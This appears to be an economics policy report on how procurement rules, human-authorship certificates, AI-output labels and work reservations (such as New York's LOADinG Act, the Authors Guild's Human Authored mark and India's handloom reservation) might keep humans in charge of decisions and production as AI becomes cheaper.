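In another respect, the comparison is too optimistic, because exchanges log every order, whereas an ordinary firm doesn't log every decision and holds its own records. Korajczyk and Murphy could use about 60 billion messages, each with a trader code and a timestamp in milliseconds, and IIROC could calculate its bills from the same kind of data. Even in finance, the tax collector may not have the records it needs. Euroclear France, the securities depository that collects the French transaction tax, doesn't know the exact volume of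 same-day trading, and neither does the market regulator.

Firms could also stay just inside a limit on AI decisions, but this can be more expensive than in automated trading. A trading program can wait half a second at almost no cost, whereas an insurer required to meet a minimum review time would have to pay a doctor for that time.

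## Government purchasing that requires human decision-makers

Governments are also customers, and they can buy only from firms that keep people in charge. The charges on automated trading made some automated strategies more expensive but didn't bring people back. A purchasing rule would instead guarantee revenue to firms with genuine human oversight, which would directly raise their growth rate. Other firms could still delegate everything, but they would lose the government's business.

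Most suppliers have private customers too, however. A company could put people in charge of its government work and let AI decide everything else.

### How large the buyer has to be

Suppose a company processes a million applications a year at $10 each, some for the government and the rest for private clients. Genuine oversight costs $2 per application. Private clients won't pay extra for it, but the government requires it and pays a premium. The company can oversee every application, or split into two operations and oversee only the government's. Splitting costs another $1 million a year for duplicate software, managers and procedures.

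The last column of the table shows the smallest premium that makes the company as profitable as a rival of the same size with only private clients and no oversight.

| Government's share of the work | Extra cost of one supervised operation | Extra cost of two operations | Premium needed per government application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | $2.0 million | $1.4 million | $7.00 |
| 50% | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $4.00 |
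| 80% | $2.0 million | $2.6 million | $2.50 |

The company prefers a single supervised operation only if the government buys more than half of its work. If the government spreads its contracts evenly among suppliers, it must account for more than half of the market to meet that threshold. A larger premium doesn't lower the threshold, because the company earns the premium on government applications whether or not it splits its operation. The premium only determines whether government work is worth having. With exactly half of the market, the government has to pay $14 for something that costs private clients $10.

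The threshold also moves with the cost of oversight. If that rises to $4 per application, the government needs 75% of the market.

Specialists that work only for the government need a premium of just $2, so they can underbid the mixed company in every row. If the government required suppliers to supervise their private work too, that would rule out splitting, but a mixed company with a 20% government share would then need a premium of $10 instead of $7, and specialists would win even more easily. In a market like this, a purchasing rule would keep some firms with genuine oversight in business without changing how private clients' applications are decided.

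### New York's LOADinG Act

The New York State Assembly's *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act* (2024), or LOADinG Act, enacted that December, barred state agencies from buying any service or system that relied on automated decision-making without "continued and operational meaningful human review". The rule covered only public benefits and anything with a material impact on a person's rights, safety or welfare. Agencies, and contractors acting for them, had to meet the same condition when they used AI themselves.

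Unlike the policies Green examined, the Act defined meaningful human review. Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limitations, be trained to use it, and have the authority to approve, deny or change its decisions. But the definition didn't require that they have enough time for each case, so an agency could have met it with trained officials who approved every decision the system made, much as insurers are alleged to have done with doctors.

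The Act also barred agencies from using automated systems in ways that caused public employees to lose their jobs, hours or pay. Agencies could not transfer employees' existing duties, or future duties "ordinarily performed by employees", to such systems.

The purchasing rule was due to take effect after a year, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed its repeal on February 14, 2025, 55 days after signing the Act, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*. The table shows the main provisions in the Act, the Assembly's first amending bill, an expansion that the New York State Assembly (2025) passed that June, and a further amendment from the New York State Senate (2026).

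| Signed | Human review as a condition of purchase | Human review of agencies' own AI | Whose existing duties agencies can't transfer to AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | Required | Required | State employees |
| February 2025 | Repealed | Repealed | State employees |
| December 2025 | Not restored | Restored within impact assessments | School district and public university employees added |
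| February 2026 | Not restored | Repealed | County, city, town and village employees added |

Even the December 2025 version was weak. It required an impact assessment for tools "permitted under" another section with meaningful human review, but that section only required agencies to publish a list of their tools. The legislature repealed this version within two months, again before it took effect.

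New York therefore has no purchasing rule requiring human review at the end of 2026. It has a job protection law that covers nearly every public employer in the state and expires in July 2028. The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical history by a conservative think tank, notes that the job protections were added three days before the original bill passed. The legislature dropped only one of them, the ban on transferring future duties.

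The surviving protections could still influence which suppliers do well, since software that helps officials is easier to sell to an agency than software that replaces them. But the protections apply only to AI that may directly affect the public, and they don't require anyone to check its output.

### Signs of compliance

The amended law requires the state's technology office to publish an inventory of agencies' AI systems. Only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported any in the first inventory, listing 19 programs in total, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026). Agencies report their own systems, and the office doesn't validate their answers.

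Several well-known systems were missing. The Department of Motor Vehicles reported two AI tools but left out the facial recognition it has used since 2010. The Office of Children and Family Services reported nothing, although it had publicized a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train its caseworkers. Some omissions may be legitimate, because agencies can ask to withhold a system for privacy or safety reasons. The state hasn't disclosed how many did.

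The inventory, like Maryland's reports from insurers, doesn't show whether anyone oversees the AI. In April 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of four agencies that found they had no formal requirements for human oversight, Government Technology reported.

It is harder to say whether agencies obey the job protections. The Manhattan Institute found no formal disputes under the law, though complaints often stay private until someone rules on them. Violations are likely to come to light, because employees notice when software takes over their work and their unions have a reason to complain. In September 2025 a union in Nassau County filed a charge against the district attorney's office for automating data entry and reducing its members' overtime. The LOADinG Act didn't yet cover counties, so the union relied on its contract and on bargaining law. A missing human review is much less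 likely to produce a complaint, because applicants wrongly refused by an AI may never learn that it was involved.

### Federal rules

US federal agencies follow two memoranda that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The first, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), covers the use of AI. In it, OMB tells agencies to take "a forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach" and to remove barriers to adoption. OMB also requires minimum safeguards for *high-impact AI*, meaning AI that could have significant effects on the public.

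According to the National Law Review, these safeguards include remedies or appeals for those affected and adequate human oversight, with training and a way for people to intervene. An agency must stop or pause any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. It can waive a safeguard but must publish the waiver and a justification. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reports that agencies had until April 2026 to bring their systems into compliance or shut them down.

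The second memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchases and directs agencies to buy "effective and trustworthy AI capabilities in a timely and cost-effective manner", as MeriTalk quotes it. The safeguards apply to AI that an agency uses or acquires, so they give a supplier no advantage for keeping people in charge of the rest of its business.

M-25-21 was still the basis for federal policy in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal human resources agency, applied it to hiring. OPM advised that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official "independently reviews supporting data, evaluates the decisional logic" and adopts the AI's work. Such use doesn't count as high-impact, so the agency can skip the testing, impact assessment and monitoring otherwise required, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

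This is reasonable if the official really does all of that. But like a tax exemption for supervised tasks, it rewards agencies for claiming that the official did, and the tests they skip might have shown that the tool was faulty. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still fall outside the high-impact category.

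The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, came closer to setting a condition on suppliers. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to disclose all the AI they used on a contract and to give the government a means of human oversight, including a summary of the steps the AI took from input to output. The draft covered AI that contractors used for the work as well as AI they sold to the government (JD Supra, 2026).

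After industry objected, GSA narrowed the clause. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the version effective October 19 applies only when the government is buying AI. It excludes AI that a contractor uses internally, unless the government receives or accesses the tool or a contracting officer decides otherwise. A company that uses AI to screen applications for the government is therefore generally not covered, although a company selling the government the same AI would be.

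Overall, the federal rules favor delegating decisions to AI. They direct agencies to adopt AI quickly, require safeguards only for some uses, and provide no payment to suppliers for having humans make decisions. Agencies disclosed about 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, although AI also became more capable over that time.

### Effects beyond the contract

No one has measured whether a purchasing rule for human oversight changes how suppliers treat their other customers. Two studies of older purchasing conditions suggest it could.

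In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), Simcoe and Toffel studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private standard for green construction. They compared these cities over time with similar ones that had no such policy. Private developers in the cities with LEED policies adopted the standard more often, even though the policies didn't bind them, and local building professionals invested more in green expertise. The matching of similar cities and a further statistical check were meant to address the possibility that cities with greener residents might have seen more green construction anyway.

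This is the opposite of the two separate operations in the example. An architect who has learned the standard for a city hall can use it for an office block at little extra cost, and a developer can advertise the certificate. Government contracts could similarly train reviewers and fund better reviewing tools, making oversight cheaper for everyone. But each private application would still need a reviewer's time, so private clients would have to value human review enough to pay for it, as some buyers do with human-made art and writing.

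In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, Miller (2017) examined what happens after a purchasing condition ends. Larger US federal contractors had to take active steps to recruit minority workers throughout their workforce, not only on government contracts. Miller used annual workforce reports from 1978 to 2004 to follow workplaces before and after they first became subject to the rule. After five years, the rule had raised the Black share of their employees by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing at a similar pace after the employer stopped being a contractor.

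Miller argues that the rule led employers to improve how they screened applicants, and that they had no reason to abandon a better method once they had paid for it. Human oversight is less likely to persist this way, because most of its cost is reviewers' time, which a company saves as soon as it stops. Training, audit logs and software for checking AI decisions are closer to Miller's case, since a company pays for much of them upfront. The effect on hiring was small, and the timing of government work wasn't random, because companies choose when to seek it.

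### Ways around a purchasing rule

A company can legally keep a human-supervised unit just for government work, unless the rule covers the whole company. Other ways around the rule rely on pretence or an exception.

A supplier can pass the work to a subcontractor. GSA's clause makes the main contractor responsible for compliance but extends its requirements only to subcontractors that handle government data. New York's inventory omitted a subcontractor's AI even though the agency had publicized it.

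An agency can also waive its own rule. A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its prohibitions, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that they need no independent review and never expire.

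Programs that reserve contracts for certain kinds of firm have long attracted front companies. *United States v. Nagle* (2015), a federal appeals court decision, describes a Pennsylvania manufacturer of concrete beams that got highway work set aside for businesses with disadvantaged owners by paying an eligible company a fee to act as its front. The manufacturer's staff found the contracts and did the work, using the front company's business cards and covering the logos on their own trucks. The scheme ran for about 15 years and brought in roughly $136 million in contracts.

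A contract reserved for firms with human decision-makers would be at least as easy to abuse. A small firm with real reviewers could win the contract, send the applications to a company that lets AI decide them, and return the results under its own name. The government would have no physical equipment, such as a truck, to inspect when checking who did the work.

Unlike a regulator, a buyer supplies the cases, so it can include planted test cases like those described earlier. It can then pay for each planted error the supplier catches, instead of paying a premium on every application. If 2% of the applications are planted, paying $100 per error caught costs the government no more than a premium of $2 per application, and a supplier that approves everything earns nothing extra. This doesn't guarantee human decisions, because a second AI system might catch the errors more cheaply than a person.

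### Budget pressure on the buyer

A government agency can't go bankrupt from paying too much, so it can keep buying human decisions after private clients have stopped, though critics doubt that it will. The Manhattan Institute argues that AI offers governments a rare chance to improve services without spending more, and that New York's protections lead to slower services and higher taxes. It cites an Alan Turing Institute estimate that saving one minute on each of the British government's 143 million complex but repetitive transactions would free 1,200 person-years of work annually. The Empire Center, another critic, called the state's LOADinG Act an early Christmas present for public employee unions.

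The pressure will probably grow as AI gets cheaper. If an unsupervised application costs $10 and a reviewer adds $2, the premium is 20%. If the price falls to $4 and the reviewer still costs $2, the premium rises to 50%, and an official looking for savings is more likely to notice it.

New York's experience is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it. According to the Manhattan Institute, the sponsor of the first amendment to the Act said it was meant to address concerns that parts of the Act were unnecessarily burdensome. The governor and legislative leaders negotiated the changes in private, so the public record doesn't show how much cost mattered. But no organized group stood to lose income if the human review rule disappeared, whereas unions had such a stake in the job protections and helped draft their extension.

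Purchasing conditions can nonetheless last. In 1965 President Johnson signed the order behind the hiring rules that Miller studied, and it stayed in force through almost 60 years of budgets until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. But the prospect of repeal matters to suppliers from the start. A company that had hired reviewers as soon as New York passed its law would, within two months, have lost its reason to keep them. A multi-year contract that fixed the premium in advance would be safer for the company, because the agency would still owe the money if it dropped the condition.

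## Certificates that a work was made by humans

Private customers can also keep human producers in business if they prefer human work and can recognize it. Since 2025, several organizations have begun certifying that books were written by people, and authors can print the certifier's seal on the cover.

In the evasion condition, the premium buyers pay for certified work replaces the charge on open delegation. For the certificate to work, this premium has to exceed the extra cost of human work, and faking the certificate has to cost more than doing the work. Suppose a novel takes $30,000 worth of an author's time, while an AI can write one for almost nothing. The premium then has to be at least $6 a copy if the book sells 5,000 copies, but $60 if it sells 500, and hardly anyone would pay that much extra for a novel. Even a trusted certificate would therefore mainly help books that sell well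 anyway.

Someone who puts the seal on an AI-written novel saves the whole $30,000. To make faking unprofitable, the penalty must be about $3 million if the chance of getting caught is 1%, or $150,000 if the chance is 20%.

### What people say and what they pay

In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they were willing to pay more for creative work by a person. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people judged identical works under different labels. Paintings labelled as AI-made got lower ratings for beauty, profundity and worth, and labels had similar effects on music and news headlines. In one experiment, the AI label lowered ratings even though participants said they couldn't tell the works apart.

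Rating a story is free, so *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) tested whether the preference for human work survives when people have to pay. In the study, 654 Americans read the beginning of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half were told that ChatGPT wrote it. The other half saw only Brown's biography, which implied that he did. Participants then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing work they would do for it. A randomly drawn price decided whether they had to pay, so they had no reason to misstate how much they valued the ending.

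The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations. It changed the average payment by 0.2 cents (about 1%) and the typing time by less than 2%, but neither difference was statistically significant. About 37% of participants said afterward that they would pay more for human writing. In this group, the label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but still made no significant difference to what they paid.

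The experiment could have missed a small premium. Participants who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more for the ending. If the label's effect on ratings had carried over to payments at that rate, it would have cut them by about 1.3 cents, or 8%, which is within the experiment's margin of error. People who are halfway through a story may also care less about its author than people who are choosing a book.

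*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), a larger experiment with computer games, found no premium either. Participants designed simple games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. An AI designed other games alone, from a single prompt and without a chance to test them. Buyers could bid up to $1 to play one of these games for a minute instead of a plain version. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human designers' games. In a later study, games by creative professionals also sold for less than the AI's.

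Telling buyers who had designed a game didn't help the human designers. Across the studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the humans' when they didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Buyers had noticed the labels, since they later recalled them correctly for 93% of the games. Knowing that their money would go to the designer also made no difference.

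Given these results, the condition for a successful label is harder to meet. A human designer in the first study would have needed a premium of 10 cents, or 27%, to match the price of the AI's games, and a larger one to recover anything for the extra time.

However, an AI had written the code for every game, so the label distinguished a person working with AI from AI working alone. Buyers might respond more to a promise that nobody used AI. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people rated art lower when it had an AI label, even when the AI had only assisted a human artist. Conlon and Schwardmann also caution that their results may not apply to markets dominated by stars, such as music and books.

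Buyers are more likely to pay a premium for human-made work when each object is unique. The economist Alex Imas describes an experiment with art prints in *What will be scarce?* (2026). Bidders offered 44% more for a human-made print if it was the only copy, but only 21% more for an AI-made one, apparently because they felt that an AI could always make another. If both prints were worth $100 as one of many copies, the human-made one would be worth $144 as a single copy and the AI-made one $121, a premium of 19%. This doesn't help novelists who hope to sell thousands of identical books.

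Imas expects spending to shift toward work in which the person is part of what customers pay for, such as teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. These customers mostly don't need a certificate, because they can see who is serving them. A premium for human work is least likely for functional goods. Someone who orders a spreadsheet or files an insurance claim mainly wants the result to be right. Earlier research that Conlon and Schwardmann cite found a weaker preference for human labor when a purchase has little symbolic meaning. Banerjee and Wang's model, in which firms keep human teams because customers pay more for their work, therefore needs better evidence of that premium than these experiments provide.

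### Four certificates for books

The Authors Guild, the main US writers' organization, launched its Human Authored mark in January 2025. Writers' unions in Britain and Canada followed in 2026 with marks of the same name. Books By People, a British company, works with publishers instead of individual authors.

| Scheme | Who can apply | AI help allowed | How a book gets the mark | Uptake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
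| Authors Guild, US | Authors of books published in the US | Spelling and grammar corrections, indexes, research, very general brainstorming | Author signs a license agreement | More than 3,000 authors and 5,000 titles by early 2026 |
| Society of Authors, UK | Members, for books from 2020 onward | No AI-generated text | Author registers the book and downloads the logo | More than 1,400 authors and 2,000 books by September 2026 |
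| Writers' Union of Canada | Members | Assistance such as research and outlining | Author certifies the book | Opened in late November 2026 to almost 3,000 members |
| Books By People, UK | Publishers that join | Spelling and formatting | Company reviews evidence of how the author wrote it | Four founding publishers in October 2025 |

The British figures come from Dillon's progress report on the scheme, *Human Authored* (2026), and the Canadian figures come from Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). Literary Hub reported the American uptake.

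The three unions use the same words for slightly different promises. The Canadian mark lets an author use AI to outline a book. The American mark allows AI outlines only "at a very high level", according to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*. Letting an AI develop the plot or characters violates the spirit of the American mark, but the formal definition covers only the text, so someone who asked an AI for a detailed plot and wrote it up by hand could arguably still qualify. The Books By People definition, quoted by Rare Book Monthly, closes this gap by requiring that structure, voice and character development come from the author.

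The Authors Guild certifies books as human-written without reading them. It says it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text, so it relies on authors to promise that they wrote their books. Guild members pay nothing, while others pay $10 per title and must prove their identity to an outside company. Literary Hub wrote that authors submit their work for third-party verification, so even people in the book trade may overestimate what the mark means.

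Falsely certifying a book as human-written breaches the license and infringes the Authors Guild's trademark, and it may also be consumer fraud. The Guild says that cheats "may have to pay significant damages" and that the risks will outweigh any benefit. Whether they do depends on how often the Guild catches cheats. It relies on its own monitoring and on reports from authors and readers, and it expects to need at least one employee to do this. Anyone can look up a title in the public database described in the Guild's *Human Authored Certification*. A lookup can show that a book carries the mark without being registered, but not that an AI wrote a registered book.

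The Guild objects when people call its certification an honor system, because publishers also rely on authors' signed promises that their work is original. The comparison is only partly fair. A publisher's editor often works with the author on the manuscript, and the publisher can demand its money back, but the Guild has neither advantage with a self-published novel. The Guild's identity checks and its yearly limit on new titles per author are probably more useful than the threat of a lawsuit, because they stop one operator from certifying hundreds of AI-written books under invented names.

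Entangled Text reports that Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires authors to disclose their use of AI. Belgian publishers are considering a no-AI mark.

### How well people and software spot AI work

Readers are unlikely to catch many fakes. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) summarizes earlier research. In six experiments with 4,600 participants, people identified AI-written personal profiles 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as chance. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55%, and readers of poetry did slightly worse than chance, at 46.6%. These studies used older models, and newer ones probably write more convincingly. People who write with AI every day are much better at identifying AI writing, at least in non-fiction.

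Abel and Johnson report similar difficulties with visual art. Buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment couldn't recognize the games designed by humans. They put the chance of a human designer at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the human designers' games. *Beauty Is Human* found that people who like a piece of AI art tend to think a person made it. Readers are therefore least likely to suspect the best fakes, which also take the most sales from human authors.

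Software can't easily verify that a human made a work. Fu and Hanaki (2025), in *Paying AI to Detect AI*, asked people to estimate how much of a news article an AI had written. On articles by GPT-4o, people did better than a detector based on ChatGPT, but they were willing to pay more for the detector's help than for another person's. Dedicated detectors may be more accurate, but Dibia notes that their accuracy varies sharply with how someone produced the text.

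Even a good detector would wrongly flag many books written by humans. Suppose AI wrote 200 of 5,000 certified books, and a detector flags 90% of those but also 2% of the human-written ones. It would flag 180 AI-written books and 96 human-written ones, so about a third of the flags would be wrong. The certifier would need further evidence before it could take anyone to court.

Authors already worry about being falsely accused of using AI. Publishers have canceled several books over suspected AI text, according to the Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers*. One was Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl*, which Hachette withdrew from future publication. Ballard denies having used AI to write it (Waring, 2026, *Should we label books as written by humans?*). In *What "Human Authored" Means… to Humans* (2026), John Degen of the Writers' Union of Canada complains of a "gotcha" trend in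 which people secretly run celebrated writing through AI detectors and publicize any imperfect result.

Dibia studied 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers and found that 4.4% alleged AI authorship. The share was highest for books about generative AI (35%), followed by gardening books (5.7%). Some reviewers used "AI-generated" just to mean shallow or formulaic. Others gave checkable evidence, such as an author who didn't exist or passages copied straight from a chatbot. A certifier could look for such traces with little effort, but a careful faker would remove them.

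### Evidence from drafts

A certifier can examine how someone made a work rather than the work itself. Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that Books By People, at its launch, certified whole publishers after evaluating sample titles and editorial practices, and that it rejected automated detectors as too easy to fool. It now also reviews each title. Books By People's *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* says the evidence includes accounts of how the author created the book, the history of the manuscript, and "signature analysis".

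Drafts make human authorship harder to fake because the faker has to produce a plausible revision history as well as a plausible novel. They also protect honest authors, who can answer an accusation with years of notes and revisions. If a reviewer needs two hours at $50 an hour, checking the drafts costs $100, which is small compared with $30,000 of writing time. The same check would be far too expensive for a product description or a stock photo.

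Drafts may not prove that a person wrote a novel, because an AI that can write a novel can probably also produce earlier drafts, with abandoned chapters and comments in the margin. Software that records every keystroke is harder to fool, but an author could still retype AI-generated text from another screen. Novelists usually work unobserved, whereas an inspector can visit a weaver's workshop and officials can watch a chess player at a tournament. As AI agents improve, evidence that an author assembles afterward will become less convincing than testimony from someone who followed the work as it was written, such as an editor who discussed each draft.

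Another advantage of certifying publishers is that they have more to lose. Suppose a publisher has 20 certified titles, and the seal adds $10,000 a year to what each one earns. If the publisher could lose its certificate over one fake, it would risk $200,000 a year to save the writing time on a single book. A self-published author with one title risks only that title's premium and whatever damages a court can collect.

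### How fakes drive out honest authors

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a market for used cars in which sellers know which cars are defective, or "lemons", but buyers don't. Buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw, which lowers the average quality and then the price. In the extreme case, this repeats until only lemons are left.

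A certificate that nobody can check can lead to the same problem. Suppose readers would pay $10 for a human-written novel and $2 for an AI-written one, a much larger gap than the experiments suggest, which favors the human author. A human author's time costs $6 per copy, as in the earlier example, and an AI's costs nothing. If readers can't tell which certified books are fakes but know roughly how many are, they pay the average value of a certified book.

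| Share of certified books that are fakes | Price of a certified book | Human author's profit per copy | Faker's profit per copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $10 | $4 | $10 |
| 25% | $8 | $2 | $8 |
| 50% | $6 | $0 | $6 |
| 75% | $4 | −$2 | $4 |

With no fakes, a human author earns $4 per certified copy, twice what a seller of openly AI-written books earns at a price of $2. The certificate adds $8 to the price, which more than covers the extra $6 it costs to have a human write the book. But a faker earns $6 more per copy than the human author whatever the share of fakes, so fakes become more common. Once a quarter of certified books are fakes, human authors earn no more than open sellers of AI books. Once more than half are, human authors lose money on every copy, and each one who gives up increases the share of fakes. When only fakes are left, certified books sell for $2, the same as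 openly AI-written ones.

To prevent this, the expected penalties for faking and the cost of disguising it have to total more than $6 per copy. A smaller total only slows the decline. If readers never learned about the fakes, the price would stay at $10, but fakers would still earn more than human authors and could spend the difference on advertising.

The market for self-published fiction shows signs of such competition. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) examines the full text of 14,419 randomly selected self-published ebooks from January 2023 to March 2026, mostly sold on Amazon. It classifies a book as having substantial AI text if a detector attributes more than 25% of the text to AI. According to Dibia's summary, such books reached commercial scale and took top sales ranks from books with no detected AI text, and none of them disclosed the use of AI.

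The study shows that human authors are losing visibility to competitors whose methods readers can't see, though this finding depends on the accuracy of the detector. The loss gives honest authors a reason to want a certificate and others a reason to fake one. The study doesn't show that certificates fail, because the books in it carried no human-made seal. Existing seals are still too rare to help readers much. Most human authors haven't registered their books, so a missing seal is weak evidence that AI wrote a book.

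### Making AI output carry the label

Governments can instead require a label on work made by AI. The Authors Guild favors this and presents its own mark as something authors can use in the meantime. The European Union and China have such rules.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Companies that offer AI generators must put machine-readable marks in synthetic text, images, audio and video, as far as technically feasible. Those who publish deepfakes must disclose them. Publishers must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An ordinary novel therefore needs no visible label, and a news site can avoid one by having an editor approve each article. The exemption is reasonable if the editor checks the facts, but the site has the same incentive to skip that check as an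 insurer has to approve denials without reviewing them.

China's labeling rules, which took effect on September 1, 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. The rules forbid removing or forging the labels. Online platforms also have to check the metadata and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated, which makes it harder to get away with deleting a label. However, a user can ask an AI company for a version without the visible label by accepting responsibility for labeling it, and the company then has to keep a record.

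An AI label hurts the seller because it makes people trust the content less. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, but intentions to share the posts by only 0.15 and 0.11. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a label modeled partly on the Chinese and European rules, also found limited effects beyond perceived accuracy. Abel and Johnson's participants were just as willing to pay for a story with an AI label, so a mandatory label might not move many sales to human authors even if everyone complied.

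Disclosing AI use also reduces trust in the person who discloses it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann that found this effect whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Honest users are therefore at a disadvantage to those who hide their use of AI.

A labeling rule that only some people follow can also mislead readers about unlabeled work. In another study that *Unspectacular Feed* describes, AI labels made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labeled AI images. If buyers come to assume that unlabeled books are human-written, a seller who leaves the label off gets the benefits of a human-made certificate without signing anything.

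A determined cheat can evade an AI label more easily than fake the Authors Guild's mark, which requires making a false promise under a verified name. The seller only has to leave the AI label off, and can blame the missing metadata on a screenshot or a file conversion. Retyping or paraphrasing a text can also destroy a hidden mark.

The AI label works better with everyone else. A few large companies produce much of the world's AI content and can mark it automatically at almost no cost per item. Regulators can fine them if they don't, and many users will never remove the marks. A human-made certificate, by contrast, requires every honest producer to apply.

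Marks on AI output could also make human certificates harder to fake. If the large AI companies marked their text reliably, the Authors Guild could scan each manuscript for a few cents before granting its seal and catch careless fakers. Others could still evade the scan by using an open-weight model that leaves no mark.

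## Work reserved for humans: Indian handlooms and tournament chess

A certificate helps buyers choose human work, but the cheaper machine-made version stays on sale. A government or a sports federation can instead ban the machine from part of the market. India reserves certain kinds of cloth for hand weavers, and the rules of chess forbid players from consulting a computer during a game. The machine is far more efficient in both cases, but the number of hand weavers in India has been falling for decades, while chess has more players than ever. The main difference is that chess fans want to watch people play, whereas most towel buyers care little about how the towel was woven.

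### India's reserved cloth

A *handloom* is a loom that a person operates without electricity. A power loom has a motor, and one worker can usually run several. India passed the Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act in 1985 to protect handloom weavers from competition with power looms. Under the Act, the government lists textile articles that people may make only on handlooms. Officials can demand information and samples, and inspect and seize cloth, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's summary, *The Handlooms (Reservation Of Articles For Production) Act, 1985*.

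The first list of articles reserved for handlooms had 22 entries. The government cut it to 11 in the 1990s, and an order from September 2008 defines the current entries, which include certain saris, towels, bedsheets and shawls. Each entry has a technical specification, so a power loom can legally weave a sari that falls outside those specifications.

The ban comes with several kinds of support. Spinning mills must pack part of their yarn in *hanks*, the loose coils that hand weavers use. The government pays for transporting yarn and covers 15% of the price of some types, up to a limit. It also offers cheap loans, insurance, and grants for looms and sheds. The two main programs together have a budget of 4.05 billion rupees for 2026–27, or a little over $40 million, according to the Press Information Bureau's *National Handloom Day 2026* (2026), a government fact sheet. That is about 1,150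 rupees a year for each of the 3.5 million people in the trade, an amount a weaver might earn in three or four days.

Since 2006 the government has also run a label, the Handloom Mark, to assure buyers that a product is handwoven. By June 2026 the government had issued 29,402 registrations, and 815 shops sold labeled products. One registration may cover many weavers, so these figures don't show how much handwoven cloth carries the label.

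Some of the government's support helps hand weavers buy electronic jacquards, which use digital controls to move the threads that form a pattern while the weaver still works the loom. According to the fact sheet, average daily production rose by 55% with these devices, and daily wages rose from 360 to 560 rupees. Hand weavers can therefore narrow the output gap with power looms by automating part of the job, much as a reviewer with better tools can check more AI decisions in a day.

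### Fewer weavers on low pay

India has counted its handlooms four times. The first census, in 1987–88, found 3.61 million looms, as The Asian Age reports in *Most weavers earn less than Rs 10000*. The table gives the later counts. The workers counted include people who do related jobs such as winding and dyeing yarn.

| Census | Handlooms | Weavers and related workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1995–96 | 3.04 million | 6.55 million |
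| 2009–10 | 2.15 million | 4.33 million |
| 2019–20 | 2.82 million | 3.52 million |

The number of workers fell by about 3% a year between the first two censuses in the table and about 2% a year between the last two, even though the ban was in force throughout. The government blamed competition from mills and power looms, along with expensive credit, weak cooperatives and marketing problems, in its Lok Sabha answer *Handloom Weavers* (2011).

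The amount of work fell less than the number of workers, because many of those who left probably wove only part-time. Between 1995–96 and 2009–10, the share of weavers who worked full-time rose from 44% to 64%, and the average weaver's working days rose from 197 to 234 a year. If the related workers followed the same pattern, total days worked fell by about 21%, while the number of workers fell by 34%.

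The latest census is harder to interpret. The number of looms rose by 31% and households in the trade rose from 2.78 to 3.14 million, but the number of workers fell. *Counting Handloom Weavers in India*, an article from the Indian economic research institute NCAER, calls this puzzling. It also compares the census with other official surveys. The census counted 2.67 million weavers, excluding related workers, while a labor survey implies only 1.45 million, even including people who run power looms. The labor survey misses some seasonal migrants, but they probably don't explain the whole gap.

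Those who stayed in the trade earn very little. In 2009–10 the average handloom household earned 3,042 rupees a month, and 99% earned less than 5,000, according to Textile Value Chain's *Number and Per Capita Income of Handloom Weavers* (2020). Ten years later, 67% of households earned less than 5,000 rupees, then worth about $70. Most of this apparent improvement was due to inflation. Consumer prices in India roughly doubled over the decade, so 5,000 rupees in 2009–10 was worth about as much as 10,000 in 2019–20, when 93% of households still earned 10,000 or less.

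Government help can raise earnings without raising hourly pay. After weavers got new sheds, their average daily earnings rose by 42%, from 328 to 465 rupees, but their average working hours rose by 60%. If both figures describe the same weavers, their hourly earnings fell by about 11%.

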